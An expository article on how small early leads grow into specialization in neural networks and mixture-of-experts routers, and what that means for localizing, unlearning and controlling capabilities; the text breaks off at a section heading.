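# Rich-get-richer specialization in neural networks and its consequences for control

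## What self-reinforcing specialization is and why control depends on it

Self-reinforcing specialization can occur while a neural network trains. If one part of the network happens to be slightly better than the rest at handling some kind of input, it receives a larger share of the training signal for those inputs, which makes it better at them and widens its lead. In this way, small differences in the network's random starting values can grow into a division of labour.

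Self-reinforcing specialization matters to anyone who wants to control what a finished model can do. Suppose a company finds that its model gives useful advice on growing dangerous viruses, and wants to remove that ability without affecting the rest. Switching off one known part may be enough if the ability is only there, but if there is a weak second copy elsewhere, the removal will seem to work until somebody revives that copy. Rich-get-richer training could plausibly lead to either situation.

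### Networks, gradients and experts

A neural network is a calculation that turns an input, such as text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Its parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers in that calculation, and a large language model has billions of them. A neuron, the smallest working unit, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero.

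Training starts from random parameters. Each step runs some examples through the network and measures the error with a formula called the loss. Calculus then gives the rate at which the loss would change with a small change in each parameter. Together, these rates are the gradient. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the step with new examples. A parameter that played no part in the output for an example has a gradient of zero there, so it learns nothing from that example. Under the usual losses, the updates also shrink as the error shrinks, so once one part of the network has got the answer right, the other parts receive only small updates.

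Researchers use ablation to find out what a part of a network contributes. They switch the part off, usually by setting its weights or output to zero, and measure what the network then does worse. This shows what the network was relying on at that moment, but not whether another part could take over the job after a little more training.

In an ordinary ("dense") network, every token, meaning a word or a fragment of one, passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer instead contains several sub-networks, the experts, and only a few of them process each token. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, name Gemini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 among the leading language models with this design, whose attraction is that a model can have far more parameters without a matching rise in computation. A small learned function, the router, decides which experts process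 which token. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, set out the standard calculation, which in slightly adapted notation is:

$$g_i(x)=\frac{e^{h_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{h_j(x)}}\qquad\qquad y=\sum_{i\in T}g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here *x* is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point in the network, *N* is the number of experts, and *h<sub>i</sub>(x)* is the router's raw score for expert *i*. The softmax on the left turns these scores into positive shares that add up to one. *T* is the set of the *k* experts with the largest shares (the "top-*k* choice"), and *E<sub>i</sub>(x)* is the output of expert *i*. The layer's output *y* is the sum of the chosen experts' outputs, each weighted by that expert's share.

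With four experts and raw scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the shares are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If *k* is 2, the output is 0.64 times the output of expert 1 plus 0.24 times that of expert 2. Some versions, such as the one in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017), pick the top *k* before applying the softmax, which would make the two weights about 0.73 and 0.27. Either way, experts 3 and 4 take no part in the calculation for this token, so the token doesn't change their weights.

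### The feedback loop

In self-reinforcing specialization, component A starts out a little better than component B at some task. The training procedure makes the size or number of A's updates increase with its lead, so A improves faster. At the next step, both the lead and the difference in training signal are larger.

Specialization reinforces itself because the part that is ahead gets more useful updates. If A and B received equally useful updates regardless of their performance, B would keep learning the task too, and the network would end up with two parts able to do it. The loop stops once A has removed most of the error, because little is left for any part to learn from. B then stays where it is, which may well be half-trained rather than untrained.

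This pattern appears in at least four places. It arises without explicit selection among ordinary neurons in a layer, because they all contribute to one prediction and so share one error. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) describes how neurons whose weights already point roughly in the right direction get larger updates, and how their progress reduces the error left for the others to learn from. In mixture-of-experts models, a router explicitly selects which experts process each token. An expert that trains on more tokens improves faster, so the router sends it even more. This cycle can end in routing collapse, where a few experts process nearly all the tokens.

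Designers can also create the initial lead deliberately. They may add a module to the network and reserve certain data for it. Or they may keep the architecture unchanged and mask gradients during training so that chosen data updates only chosen parameters, a method known as gradient routing. In both cases, it is uncertain whether later training on unlabelled data will strengthen the lead or erase it.

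### Early history: competitive learning and local experts

The idea appeared long before today's language models in competitive learning, which researchers developed in the 1970s and 1980s and which sorts unlabelled data into clusters. In its simplest form, the unit whose weights are closest to an input is the winner, and only the winner's weights change, moving slightly closer to the input. This makes the same unit more likely to be the closest when a similar input arrives. In *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, Jacobs and Jordan combined competitive learning with ordinary learning from inputs paired with correct outputs, so that several networks could divide a task among themselves.

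Shazeer and colleagues trace the mixture-of-experts approach to *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991), which described a procedure for training separate expert networks and a gating network that chooses between them. The procedure was meant to reduce interference, which occurs when a single network learns different subtasks on different occasions and keeps disturbing what it has already learned. Using separate experts would confine each correction to the expert responsible. The experts were "local" in that their weights were decoupled from one another and each expert would often end up handling only a small region of the possible inputs.

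Getting that outcome depended on the loss. Earlier versions blended the experts' outputs and scored the blend:

$$L=\Big\|\,d-\sum_i p_i\,o_i\Big\|^2$$

where *d* is the desired output, *o<sub>i</sub>* the output of expert *i* and *p<sub>i</sub>* its share according to the gating network. Under this loss each expert has to fill in whatever error the others leave, so a change in one shifts the target for all. Jacobs and colleagues objected that this coupling tends to spread every case over many experts. They proposed scoring each expert on the whole answer:

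$$L=\sum_i p_i\,\|d-o_i\|^2$$

An expert's share of a case rises when its error is below the weighted average of all the experts' errors and falls when its error is above that average.

That sets up competition, but with an awkward feature early in training. Take two experts with equal shares, one at a distance of 2 from the right answer and the other at a distance of 3 (the numbers are invented). The correction to each expert's output is proportional to its share times its distance, so the worse expert gets the larger correction, 3 against 2. Any rich-get-richer effect has to come through the gating network. The version that Jacobs and colleagues preferred was

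$$L=-\log\sum_i p_i\,e^{-\frac12\|d-o_i\|^2}$$

which weights each correction by how well the expert fits the case relative to the others. For the same two experts the corrections come to about 1.85 for the better one and 0.23 for the worse. The leader now learns eight times as fast, before the gating network has changed at all.

*Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1991) gave an early, clear description of this self-reinforcing loop. Gradient descent on the mixture's loss raises the share of experts that do better than average on a case, and it also makes each expert better at the cases where its share is high.

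The modern layer only partly follows the competitive version. It adds up the outputs of the chosen experts, much as the older blended loss did, and relies on the top-*k* choice to exclude most experts. Experts that the router often picks together can therefore still learn to compensate for each other's errors, and they may not work well when used separately.

### What control, unlearning and relearning mean

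Control over a capability means being able to inspect, restrict, remove or change it by acting on a known part of the network. An operator might inspect the capability by checking whether that part is active during a conversation, or restrict it by turning the part on only for vetted biologists. Removing the capability means permanently deleting the part, and changing it means retraining the part while the rest of the network stays fixed. A filter that blocks certain answers also controls what users receive, but it leaves the capability in the network.

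Unlearning is the removal of something a trained model has learned, without training a new model from scratch. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that it should mean making the model approximately indistinguishable, by a stated measure of distance, from one retrained on the same data without the part to be forgotten. They argue that training a model to refuse, give a replacement answer or become confused about a topic should have a different name. Under their definition, the lowest score on the forgotten topic is not necessarily the best, because a retrained model may still answer some questions partly right from general knowledge, and a model that refuses everything no longer resembles it.

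The definition fits a request to delete particular documents better than a request to delete an ability. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a capability may come from records nobody can identify, so a convenient set of data to forget would miss some of them. In practice, experimenters use forget data to represent the capability they want to be able to remove and retain data to represent what they want to keep. The retrained model is still the best standard for comparison when training it is feasible. Xu and colleagues want separate evidence on whether the target's influence fell, unrelated information survived, general performance held up, and the removal withstands recovery attempts and later updates. They also ask whether the tests covered every place where the information could persist, which in a deployed system includes search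 indexes and stored memories as well as parameters.

A relearning test is one such recovery attempt. After removal, the experimenter fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) and measures how quickly the capability returns. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) fine-tunes on the forget data itself and tracks the gain from the start of relearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which the fine-tuning data is harmless and does not overlap with the content the experimenter is testing for.

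The speed at which an altered model relearns a removed topic means little unless it is compared with the speed of a model that never trained on the forget data. Any capable model can pick up a new topic fairly fast, because reading, arithmetic and related subjects all help. If the altered model needs twenty steps of fine-tuning and the other needs five hundred, some of what the altered model learned from that data survived the removal.

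### Even use, specialization, localization and separability

Four properties are easy to run together in this subject, and a network can have some of them without the rest.

Even use is a matter of traffic: each component gets about the same amount of work. Falke and colleagues measure it for experts as

$$U=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\!\left(f_i,\tfrac1N\right)$$

where *f<sub>i</sub>* is the fraction of tokens that the router sends to expert *i*. *U* equals 1 when every expert gets exactly its equal share. Designers often aim for this with load balancing, meaning any rule or penalty that pushes experts towards equal use. But equal totals leave open who gets what. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, note that single inputs can each concentrate on a different expert while the totals stay balanced. A router that dealt out tokens at random would also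 produce balanced totals.

Specialization means that a component responds to, or is necessary for, some inputs or tasks much more than others. Falke and colleagues measure one kind with "routing purity", the share of each expert's tokens that come from its most common subject, averaged over the experts. This measure suits specialties with obvious labels. But an expert might also specialize in a scattered collection of narrow patterns with no common theme, which Lasy and colleagues call superposed specialization. Its purity by subject could then be low even though the router is highly selective.

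Localization means that a capability is present in an identified set of parameters. Separability is the degree to which someone can remove a localized capability without harming others or leaving a usable copy behind. Control by removal needs separability, which is the hardest of the four to establish.

In an invented example of the gap, a network's router sends each token to one of four experts. The training text is split equally among cooking, law, chemistry and football. Each expert gets a quarter of the tokens, so use is even and *U* is 1. The experts have also specialized: 94% of each one's tokens come from a single subject, giving a purity of 0.94. Switching off the chemistry expert lowers the network's score on four-choice chemistry questions from 90% to 27%, about what guessing would give, so this ablation has located chemistry.

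Then somebody tries to ship the network without its chemistry expert. The removal has two faults, either of which would be enough to spoil it. First, the score on cookery questions drops from 88% to 61%, because the stray 6% of that expert's tokens included grams, litres and degrees, which recipes depend on. Second, the network relearns chemistry quickly. After a user fine-tunes it on fifty chemistry questions, it scores 84% on new ones, while a similar network that never trained on chemistry reaches only 35% after the same fine-tuning. The remaining experts and the layers they share evidently held most of a second version of the chemistry knowledge, which ablation had not revealed.

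### Isolation or visibility

So does the feedback make a capability easier to isolate, or does it only decide which part is most visible?

Self-reinforcing specialization could plausibly isolate a capability in one component. Components that fall behind get less signal for the task, so they should learn less of it, and a strong enough loop should leave one component with the capability and the others with almost nothing. But the loop may only make the capability visible, because falling behind stops a component from learning more without erasing what it learned before the leader pulled ahead. The leader may also have built its skill on general-purpose machinery that many other tasks share.

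The two accounts differ on how much the trailing parts learn before their learning signal runs out, and on how much of the leading part's work serves only the one capability. A lower score after ablation is consistent with both. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to measure how well the rest of the network does its other work once the part is removed, and how fast it relearns the capability compared with a network that never had it.

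## How a small early lead turns neurons into winners and losers

In a small enough network, algebra can show exactly how much a trailing component learns before its training signal runs out. Researchers usually do this with a deep linear network, a stack of weight layers with no other function between them. Such a network can only represent straight-line relationships between input and output, but *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) showed that it learns in a highly non-linear way that changes with depth.

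### When a lead grows

In a simple example, a network has two parallel pathways, each a chain of *N* weights. A pathway's strength *s* is the product of its weights. The network's output is *s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>, the target is 1, and both pathways learn from the same error, *e* = 1 − *s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>2</sub>. The loss is *e*²/2.

Suppose also that the weights are balanced, meaning that every weight in a chain has the same size *a*, so that *s* = *a<sup>N</sup>*. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error times the product of the other weights in its chain, which is *e a*<sup>*N*−1</sup>. Adding up the effect of all *N* weights on their product gives

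$$\frac{ds}{dt}=N\,a^{N-1}\cdot e\,a^{N-1}=N\,s^{\,2-2/N}\,e$$

In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) proved this growth law for the separate components that a single deep linear network learns. The algebra is the same for parallel pathways. The proof assumes that training takes very small steps.

Now start the pathways at strengths of 0.002 and 0.001.

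| Layers | Growth rule | Leader ends at | Other pathway ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *e* | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2*se* | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3*s*<sup>4/3</sup>*e* | 0.97 | 0.03 |

With one layer, both pathways gain the same amount, so the early lead hardly matters by the end. With two, they grow at the same percentage rate, like two bank accounts with the same interest, and the ratio stays at 2 to 1 throughout. With three, the stronger pathway has the higher percentage rate. The ratio is 3 to 1 by the time the leader reaches 0.01, 7.5 to 1 when it reaches 0.1, and about 28 to 1 at the end. (The end point follows from the fact that *s*<sub>2</sub><sup>−1/3</sup> − *s*<sub>1</sub><sup>−1/3</sup> never changes. It starts at 10 − 7.94 = 2.06, and the only strengths that add up to 1 with that difference are 0.966 and 0.034.)

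For one pathway to take nearly everything, growth has to be faster than proportional to strength. The two-layer case shows that a widening gap is not enough. The leader gains twice as much at every step and the gap grows from 0.001 to 0.33, but the other pathway still ends up doing a third of the job.

The outcome also depends on the error that the pathways share. In the three-layer race, the loser grows 34-fold and stops only because the leader has removed the error both were learning from. Trained alone from the same start, the loser would also have reached a strength of 0.9, taking only about a quarter longer than the leader would have taken alone. Deleting the leader after training raises the error back to 0.97, and the loser starts growing again from 0.034. It then reaches 0.9 in about 30% of the time a new pathway starting at 0.001 would need.

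Weight decay, which many training recipes use to pull every weight steadily towards zero, can change this. With three layers, even slight decay eventually removes the loser, because its error signal is weaker relative to its size than the leader's and can't offset the decay. With two balanced layers, the ratio persists even with decay.

The outcome also depends on the starting strengths. If the three-layer pathways start a hundred times stronger, at 0.2 and 0.1, they end at 0.73 and 0.27, because their ratio has less room to grow before the error is gone. If one pathway starts with a lead of only 10% (0.0011 against 0.001), the two end at about 0.67 and 0.33 with three layers, but at 0.98 and 0.02 with twenty.

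Arora and colleagues tested the growth law experimentally by training networks to fill in missing entries in tables of numbers, including real film ratings. As they added layers, the strengths of the learned components changed more slowly when small and faster when large, leaving a few strong components and many weak ones.

### What decides the race, and what can reverse it

In *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022) studied whole matrices instead of single strengths and found that tiny initial differences can lead one pathway to take over a feature. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023), handicapping one pathway early in training also led the other to learn more of the feature, and the effect grew as depth increased from 2 layers to 13.

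A pathway also gains an advantage if it is useful for several tasks. *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) describes learning as a race in which the most widely shared structure dominates, at least when the starting weights are small. This is probably because a pathway that serves four subjects gets updates from all four. So the pathway that ends up handling chemistry may well also handle cookery.

All of these results assume small steps, and large ones can reverse them. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) compares the curvature of the loss at different solutions. Gradient descent can't settle where the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the step size, because it keeps overshooting. In the three-layer example, the curvature is 3 if one pathway does everything and about 2.4 if the two share equally. A step size of 0.7 puts the limit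 at about 2.9, so gradient descent can settle at the second solution but not the first.

Training with large steps begins as it does with small steps, with one pathway pulling ahead. As that pathway nears the target, the output starts to swing above and below the target. These swings gradually transfer strength to the other pathway until the loss curvature is low enough for training to settle. The effect needs at least three layers, because with two layers the curvature is the same however strength is divided between the pathways.

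Kim and Lee proved the curvature result for linear networks and saw the same rebalancing in small two-pathway networks with a smooth non-linear function. They argue that training in practice often runs at the edge of this instability. If they are right, a lead that looks decisive halfway through training may be temporary. They have not extended the analysis to mixture-of-experts models or to attention, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens.

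### Unequal layers at the start

So far the leader has started with a greater strength. But two neurons can contribute exactly the same amount at the start and still learn at very different speeds, because of how each divides its strength between its input and output weights. If *h* is a neuron's output weight and *w* its list of input weights, the imbalance is λ = *h*<sup>2</sup> − ‖*w*‖<sup>2</sup>, where ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*. For two linear layers whose input weights already point in the right direction, the growth rule becomes

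$$\frac{ds}{dt}=e\sqrt{4s^2+\lambda^2}$$

which reduces to 2*se* when λ is zero. Let both neurons start at a strength of 0.001, one with an imbalance of 1 and the other with none. The first initially grows about 500 times as fast, and they end at 0.996 and 0.004. Two layers are enough for a near-total winner after all, provided that the neurons' imbalances differ.

Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, worked out when this happens in a linear network with two hidden neurons. They tested whether the faster neuron finishes learning before the slower one makes much progress. They varied both neurons' imbalances and found that a single neuron learned the task once the faster neuron's imbalance passed a sharp threshold, which rose with the slower neuron's imbalance.

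Jarvis and colleagues then studied non-linear networks by training a "student" network to imitate how a fixed "teacher" network labels random inputs. Earlier research had suggested that students with S-shaped activation functions specialize and students with ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero, do not. By changing only the starting weights, the researchers got ReLU students to specialize and S-shaped students not to. The strongest influence was how unequal the student's output weights were.

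Control methods that act on a network's important parts need some parts to be more important than others. One of the paper's experiments illustrates this with elastic weight consolidation, which protects an old skill by penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for it. When one student neuron had specialized in the first task, a range of penalties let the student learn a second task and keep the first. When several neurons shared the first task redundantly, they all looked equally important, so a strong penalty froze the whole network and a weak one let it forget the first task.

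The evidence outside such toy tasks is thin. Jarvis and colleagues trained a network to compress and rebuild images of simple 3D shapes, and made the encoder's early weights smaller and its last layer's weights larger. Individual numbers in the compressed code then corresponded more cleanly to single properties of the image, and reconstruction quality stayed about the same. They call this result preliminary. Their theory also depends on the strong assumption that each neuron's input weights line up with the right direction early in training.

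Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, dropped that assumption. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights by ten and dividing its output weight by ten leaves its contribution unchanged but alters how it learns, because the updates that turn the input weights towards a feature are proportional to the output weight.

In Wang's main example, eight student neurons start with the same direction and an equal share of the output, and the target is a single ReLU neuron that points elsewhere. If all eight have the same imbalance, they turn together and each ends up contributing an eighth of the output. If instead one neuron has an imbalance of +32 and the other seven have −32, the +32 neuron learns the whole target and the contributions of the other seven fall to zero. By Wang's formulas, the +32 neuron at first turns about 65,000 times as fast as the others.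 The trained networks compute the same function in both cases, so nobody could tell from the outputs whether one neuron or eight produced them.

Wang proved that slower neurons don't learn a share of the task later in this setting, because the favoured neuron reduces the shared error so quickly that the others barely turn afterwards. They end up pointing in almost the same direction as they started, with output weights near zero. They have learned much less than the loser of the three-layer race, which had learned 3% of the task.

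The proof covers one feature, inputs drawn at random from a bell curve, very small steps and a starting direction within 60 degrees of the target. Its imbalances are far more extreme than those in ordinary random starts. The favoured neuron's output weight is about 5.7, while its input weights have a total length of about 0.02. Wang also ran an experiment with two features and eight neurons that started in different directions. Giving the positive imbalance to a different pair of neurons changed which neurons learned the features in all 20 repetitions, as long as one of the pair started near each feature. When both started nearer the first feature, other neurons sometimes kept part of the second, so which neurons learned a feature didn't depend on imbalance alone.

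### Amplifying the inputs that matter

Neurons also differ in how heavily they weight each input. In the main experiment of *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, a network of 512 ReLU neurons had to compute the product of 4 of its 35 input numbers, with no indication of which 4 mattered. With enough data, only 9 neurons became strongly correlated with the answer. In those 9, the weights on the 4 relevant inputs grew much larger than those on the other 31.

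The basic mean-field theory does not capture this effect. It replaces the influence of all the other neurons with an average and treats every neuron as a random draw from the same distribution, so it cannot represent a few neurons growing much faster than the rest. It predicted roughly when the network would begin to learn, but badly underestimated how fast the network would improve after that. A revised version gives each input its own adjustable variance. The weights on a useful input are then pulled less strongly towards zero, so they grow, which weakens the pull further. The revised theory closely matched the networks' errors across different amounts of data and noise.

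The match is good evidence that useful inputs are amplified, but weaker evidence that neurons compete. The repaired theory still has no direct interaction between individual neurons, so the idea that the leading neurons held the others back by using up the error remains a hypothesis. The theory also covers only two-layer networks, works best on targets that depend on few inputs, and describes the end state of training but not how the network gets there.

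### Neurons that settle on one feature or cluster

If each neuron specializes in one task, it might be possible to work out what a network can do by examining its neurons one at a time. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) tested how far this works in networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons. Their data had 25 clusters, and the answer depended on a different input in each cluster. The networks did not receive the cluster labels.

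A neuron counted as specialized if its weights pointed almost entirely towards the inputs that identify one cluster and predict its answer. A second measure was whether more than half of the neuron's activity, averaged over the clusters, came from that same cluster. The active neurons were the smallest set that accounted for 99.9% of total importance.

| Activation function | Active neurons (of 4,096) | Specialized by weights (% of active) | Fire mainly for their cluster (% of specialized) |
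|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16 | 66 |
| GELU | 431 | 78 | 46 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44 | 96 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58 | 72 |

GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. ReGLU and SwiGLU multiply two signals so that one can gate the other, and many current language models use SwiGLU. Neurons with randomly redrawn weight directions almost never counted as specialized, so these percentages are not due to chance.

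The two measures often disagree. In the GELU network, more than three-quarters of the active neurons have weights that point at one cluster, but fewer than half of those fire mainly for that cluster. Labelling neurons by their weights would therefore make many look single-purpose when most of their activity comes from other clusters. Only about a third of the active GELU neurons and about a tenth of the active ReLU neurons pass both tests. The share of neurons that are active also varies, from 6% of the layer with SwiGLU to 95% with ReLU on the same data.

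*Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) analyses wide two-layer student networks that learn to imitate equally wide teachers. At first, the student's neurons collectively learn the simplest parts of the target, its linear and quadratic components, while no student neuron resembles any particular teacher neuron more than slightly. Much later, individual student neurons begin to match individual teacher neurons.

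Zhou and colleagues estimate that the wait grows steeply with the number of neurons. For an activation function with a cubic component, doubling the width would make the wait nearly eight times as long. So a network can learn a good part of a task before any neuron has a role in it, and anyone looking for a responsible neuron during that stage would find none. The analysis assumes random inputs, fixed output weights and very small steps, and the estimate applies to very wide networks.

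The loss curve does little to distinguish the two stages. In *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026) built a simplified model in which neurons have no individual identity. The model still predicted the loss of real networks on simple tasks, including one where the neurons had clearly specialized. Its predictions were worse on some other tasks, where specialization mattered more.

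### Units that never win

As a neuron specializes, it can also stop responding to some examples. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied nearly the smallest possible case, a network with two ReLU neurons and two training examples. Once the network classifies both examples correctly, each neuron gradually specializes in one and stops responding to the other. A ReLU neuron that responds to no examples gets no gradient. It is then dead, and only a change in earlier layers can revive it.

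Competitive learning has the same problem in a purer form, because only the winner, the unit closest to the input, moves. Suppose all the inputs lie between 0 and 10 and three units start at 3, 8 and 40. The third unit is never the closest, so it stays at 40. One old remedy moves the losing units a little as well, so they drift towards the data. Another handicaps units that win too often, an idea that reappears in load balancing for mixture-of-experts models.

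Dead units are now a practical problem in sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to interpret language models. A sparse autoencoder approximates the list of numbers at some point inside a model as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a dictionary of thousands. In the common design, only the *k* latents with the highest scores for an input are used. The others get no gradient from that input, and a latent that never makes the top *k* is called dead.

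Without a remedy, most of an autoencoder's latents can die. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), autoencoders with 16,384 latents, trained on the language model Qwen3-8B, had 61% to 83% of their latents dead, depending on the layer. More latents die when fewer can be active at once. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which used a dictionary of 9,216 latents, about 4% were dead when 256 could be active at once, 14% at 128, and 29% at 64.

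The most common remedy for dead latents is an auxiliary loss. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a version that trains the dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones, which gives them a gradient again. In *Explanations that Transfer*, it reduced the share of dead latents from 29% to 0.4% with 64 active latents, though the three runs varied considerably. The runs in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) used such a term with a weight of only 1/32, and no more than 3 of 16,384 latents were dead at the recorded checkpoints.

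Resampling is more abrupt. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes a version that finds the latents that have never fired, picks a random input for each, and computes the part of that input that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. It then points the latent in that direction and gives it small input weights.

A third approach changes how latents compete. *Size Doesn't Matter* scores each latent by how well its direction matches the input, regardless of length. This lowered the share of dead latents from 78% to 28% in the best layer without any auxiliary loss, but only from 83% to 72% in the worst. On a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, it eliminated nearly all dead latents.

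Even when few latents are dead, some of the others may have no useful role. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data and found that, with about 15 latents active at a time, the number of dead ones rose despite the auxiliary loss. Many of these did fire occasionally, but too rarely to register in the count, which suggests that training had got stuck in a poor solution. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) found that a method called BeFOND recovered rare features better than its rivals, even after they were modified to prevent inactive latents. Rare features matter for safety because knowledge of a dangerous topic may be needed for very few inputs. If no latent represents that knowledge, someone inspecting the dictionary won't see it.

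A unit that has never won has learned nothing, so it can't be a hidden copy. Those that came close to winning, such as the pathway at 0.034, are the ones that can grow back.

### From small networks to language models

A large language model learns a vast number of overlapping skills, rather than a single target of 1 that two pathways share. Experimenters using a teacher network can check neurons against a list of the "true" features, but nobody has such a list for a language model. Its pathways also aren't separate chains, because each layer adds its output to a running total that all later layers can read. One neuron may therefore belong to thousands of pathways and be ahead in some and behind in others.

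The theories often become solvable by assuming that no neuron or pathway gets ahead of the others. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), for instance, derives a solvable equation for a network with several pathways by relying on the symmetry of the task, which makes every pathway learn equally strong components. That is reasonable for the question it studies, but the equation doesn't describe how one pathway comes to dominate the others.

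The training method may matter even more. In the pathway race, the loser falls behind because its small gradients produce small updates. Language models are usually trained with Adam or a similar method, which rescales each weight's updates by the recent size of its gradients. In an idealized version that moves every weight by the same amount at each step, the three-layer race starting from 0.002 and 0.001 ends at about 0.52 to 0.48, instead of 0.97 to 0.03. Real Adam is noisier and has momentum, so its effect is probably smaller. The image experiment by Jarvis and colleagues used Adam, and the starting weights still made a difference.

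The error in a language model also doesn't run out as cleanly as it does in a race to 1. A leading component may handle the common cases of a skill but not the unusual ones. The other components then keep receiving a useful signal and may learn overlapping versions of the skill.

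## Why mixture-of-experts routers collapse onto a few experts

In an ordinary network, a pathway that falls behind still processes every input, but an expert learns only from the tokens the router sends it. An expert that falls behind therefore loses training data as well as its share of the error.

### The routing loop

Before training, the router's weights are random, so some experts get higher scores than others by chance. Suppose expert A is among the top *k* for many tokens. The router sends those tokens to A, and the gradient from each one slightly improves A's output. The router is trained on the same loss, so gradient descent raises A's score on a token if moving weight to A from the other chosen experts would reduce the error. This happens more often as A improves. A's higher scores then bring it more tokens, which improve it further.

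Shazeer and colleagues reported in 2017 that their router tended to end up giving large weights to the same few experts every time. They noted that an earlier team had seen the same thing in 2013 and had put a hard limit on the router at the start of training to prevent it.

When a router collapses fully, the model uses only one expert and is no more powerful than a dense model, as *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) points out. The chips that hold the other experts also sit idle.

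The cycle can also run through the layers before the router, because training changes these layers and their output is the router's input. *Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters* (2026) derives the gradient for two experts and finds a term that shifts the router's input towards whichever expert has the lower loss. Routing on the raw data instead removes that term. The experiments used time-series models with small added modules as experts. Unfreezing the underlying model's layers cut routing entropy, a measure of how widely the router spreads its choices, to 0.000 with an existing method called AdaMix. The entropy did not collapse with raw-data routing.

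Routing on raw data doesn't prevent collapse if one expert is better on every input, because the router still learns to send everything to that expert. If different experts are better on different inputs, the same feedback loop can produce specialization instead.

### A winner-take-all model

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Routing in Gradient Space*, wrote the loop down as a replicator model. Biologists use such models to describe how a type that is fitter than average takes over a population. Here *p<sub>k</sub>* is expert *k*'s share of the routing, *κ<sub>k</sub>* is its competence and *ℓ<sub>k</sub>* is its loss:

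$$\frac{d\kappa_k}{dt}=\alpha\,p_k\qquad\quad \ell_k=\ell_0-a\,\kappa_k\qquad\quad \frac{dp_k}{dt}=\beta\,p_k\,(\bar\ell-\ell_k)$$

Competence grows in proportion to an expert's share, and loss falls as competence grows. An expert gains share when its loss is below the average $\bar\ell$, which weights each expert by its share. The constants α, *a* and β set the speeds. For two experts, the equations reduce to

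$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2}=\beta a\,(\kappa_1-\kappa_2)\qquad\quad \frac{d}{dt}(\kappa_1-\kappa_2)=\alpha\,(p_1-p_2)$$

Leads in competence and share widen each other. Li and colleagues proved that if expert 1 starts with more than half the share and is at least as competent as expert 2, its share tends to 1. The competence gap grows at least at a constant rate, so the logarithm of the ratio of their shares, *p*<sub>1</sub>/*p*<sub>2</sub>, grows at least as fast as the square of time.

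A smaller initial lead delays collapse but doesn't prevent it. With all three constants set to 1, if two experts start with equal competence and shares of 51% and 49%, the leader's share reaches 60% after about 4.3 units of time, 90% after 6.7 and 99% after 7.9. Starting from 50.1% and 49.9% delays each of these times by only about 3.3 units.

With more than two experts, a temporary lead doesn't guarantee that an expert will eventually dominate. The proof then requires that the leading expert's competence advantage over each of the others, summed over time, grows without limit.

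The model is only illustrative, and it leaves out much of what could stop the loop. Competence never levels off in the model, though a ceiling wouldn't necessarily prevent collapse, because the trailing expert's share can shrink too fast for it to catch up. More seriously, a single number describes how good an expert is at everything. No expert can be better than another at law but worse at cookery, so the model can't end in specialization.

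### Which experts survive when only the router learns

Xu and colleagues' analysis of softmax routing accounts for what the experts compute. In its simplest version, each expert outputs a single point, whatever the input. The router takes a weighted average of all the points, without top-*k* selection, and the loss is the squared distance from that average to a target.

The averages that the router can reach fill a shape with the experts at its corners. The best average is the point in this shape closest to the target. If that point lies on an edge or face, the shares of all experts outside that edge or face fall towards zero. Xu and colleagues proved this for cases where every expert starts with some share, provided that the loss at some stage drops below the lowest level at which the router could get stuck at a worse solution.

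For example, suppose three experts are at (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), and the target is at (0, −0.2). The closest reachable point is (0, 0), halfway between the first two experts. Starting from equal shares, the router ends up giving those two half each and the third nothing. But the third expert is the closest to the target, at a distance of 0.7, while the others are each 1.02 away. Whether an expert keeps its traffic depends on what it adds to the mixture, so an expert that gets none may still be good at the task on its own.

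Xu and colleagues also simulated four arrangements of three to eight experts. After 2,000 units of time, the experts expected to lose under the theory held a combined share of 0.1% to 0.3%.

### Why a suppressed expert gets so little correction

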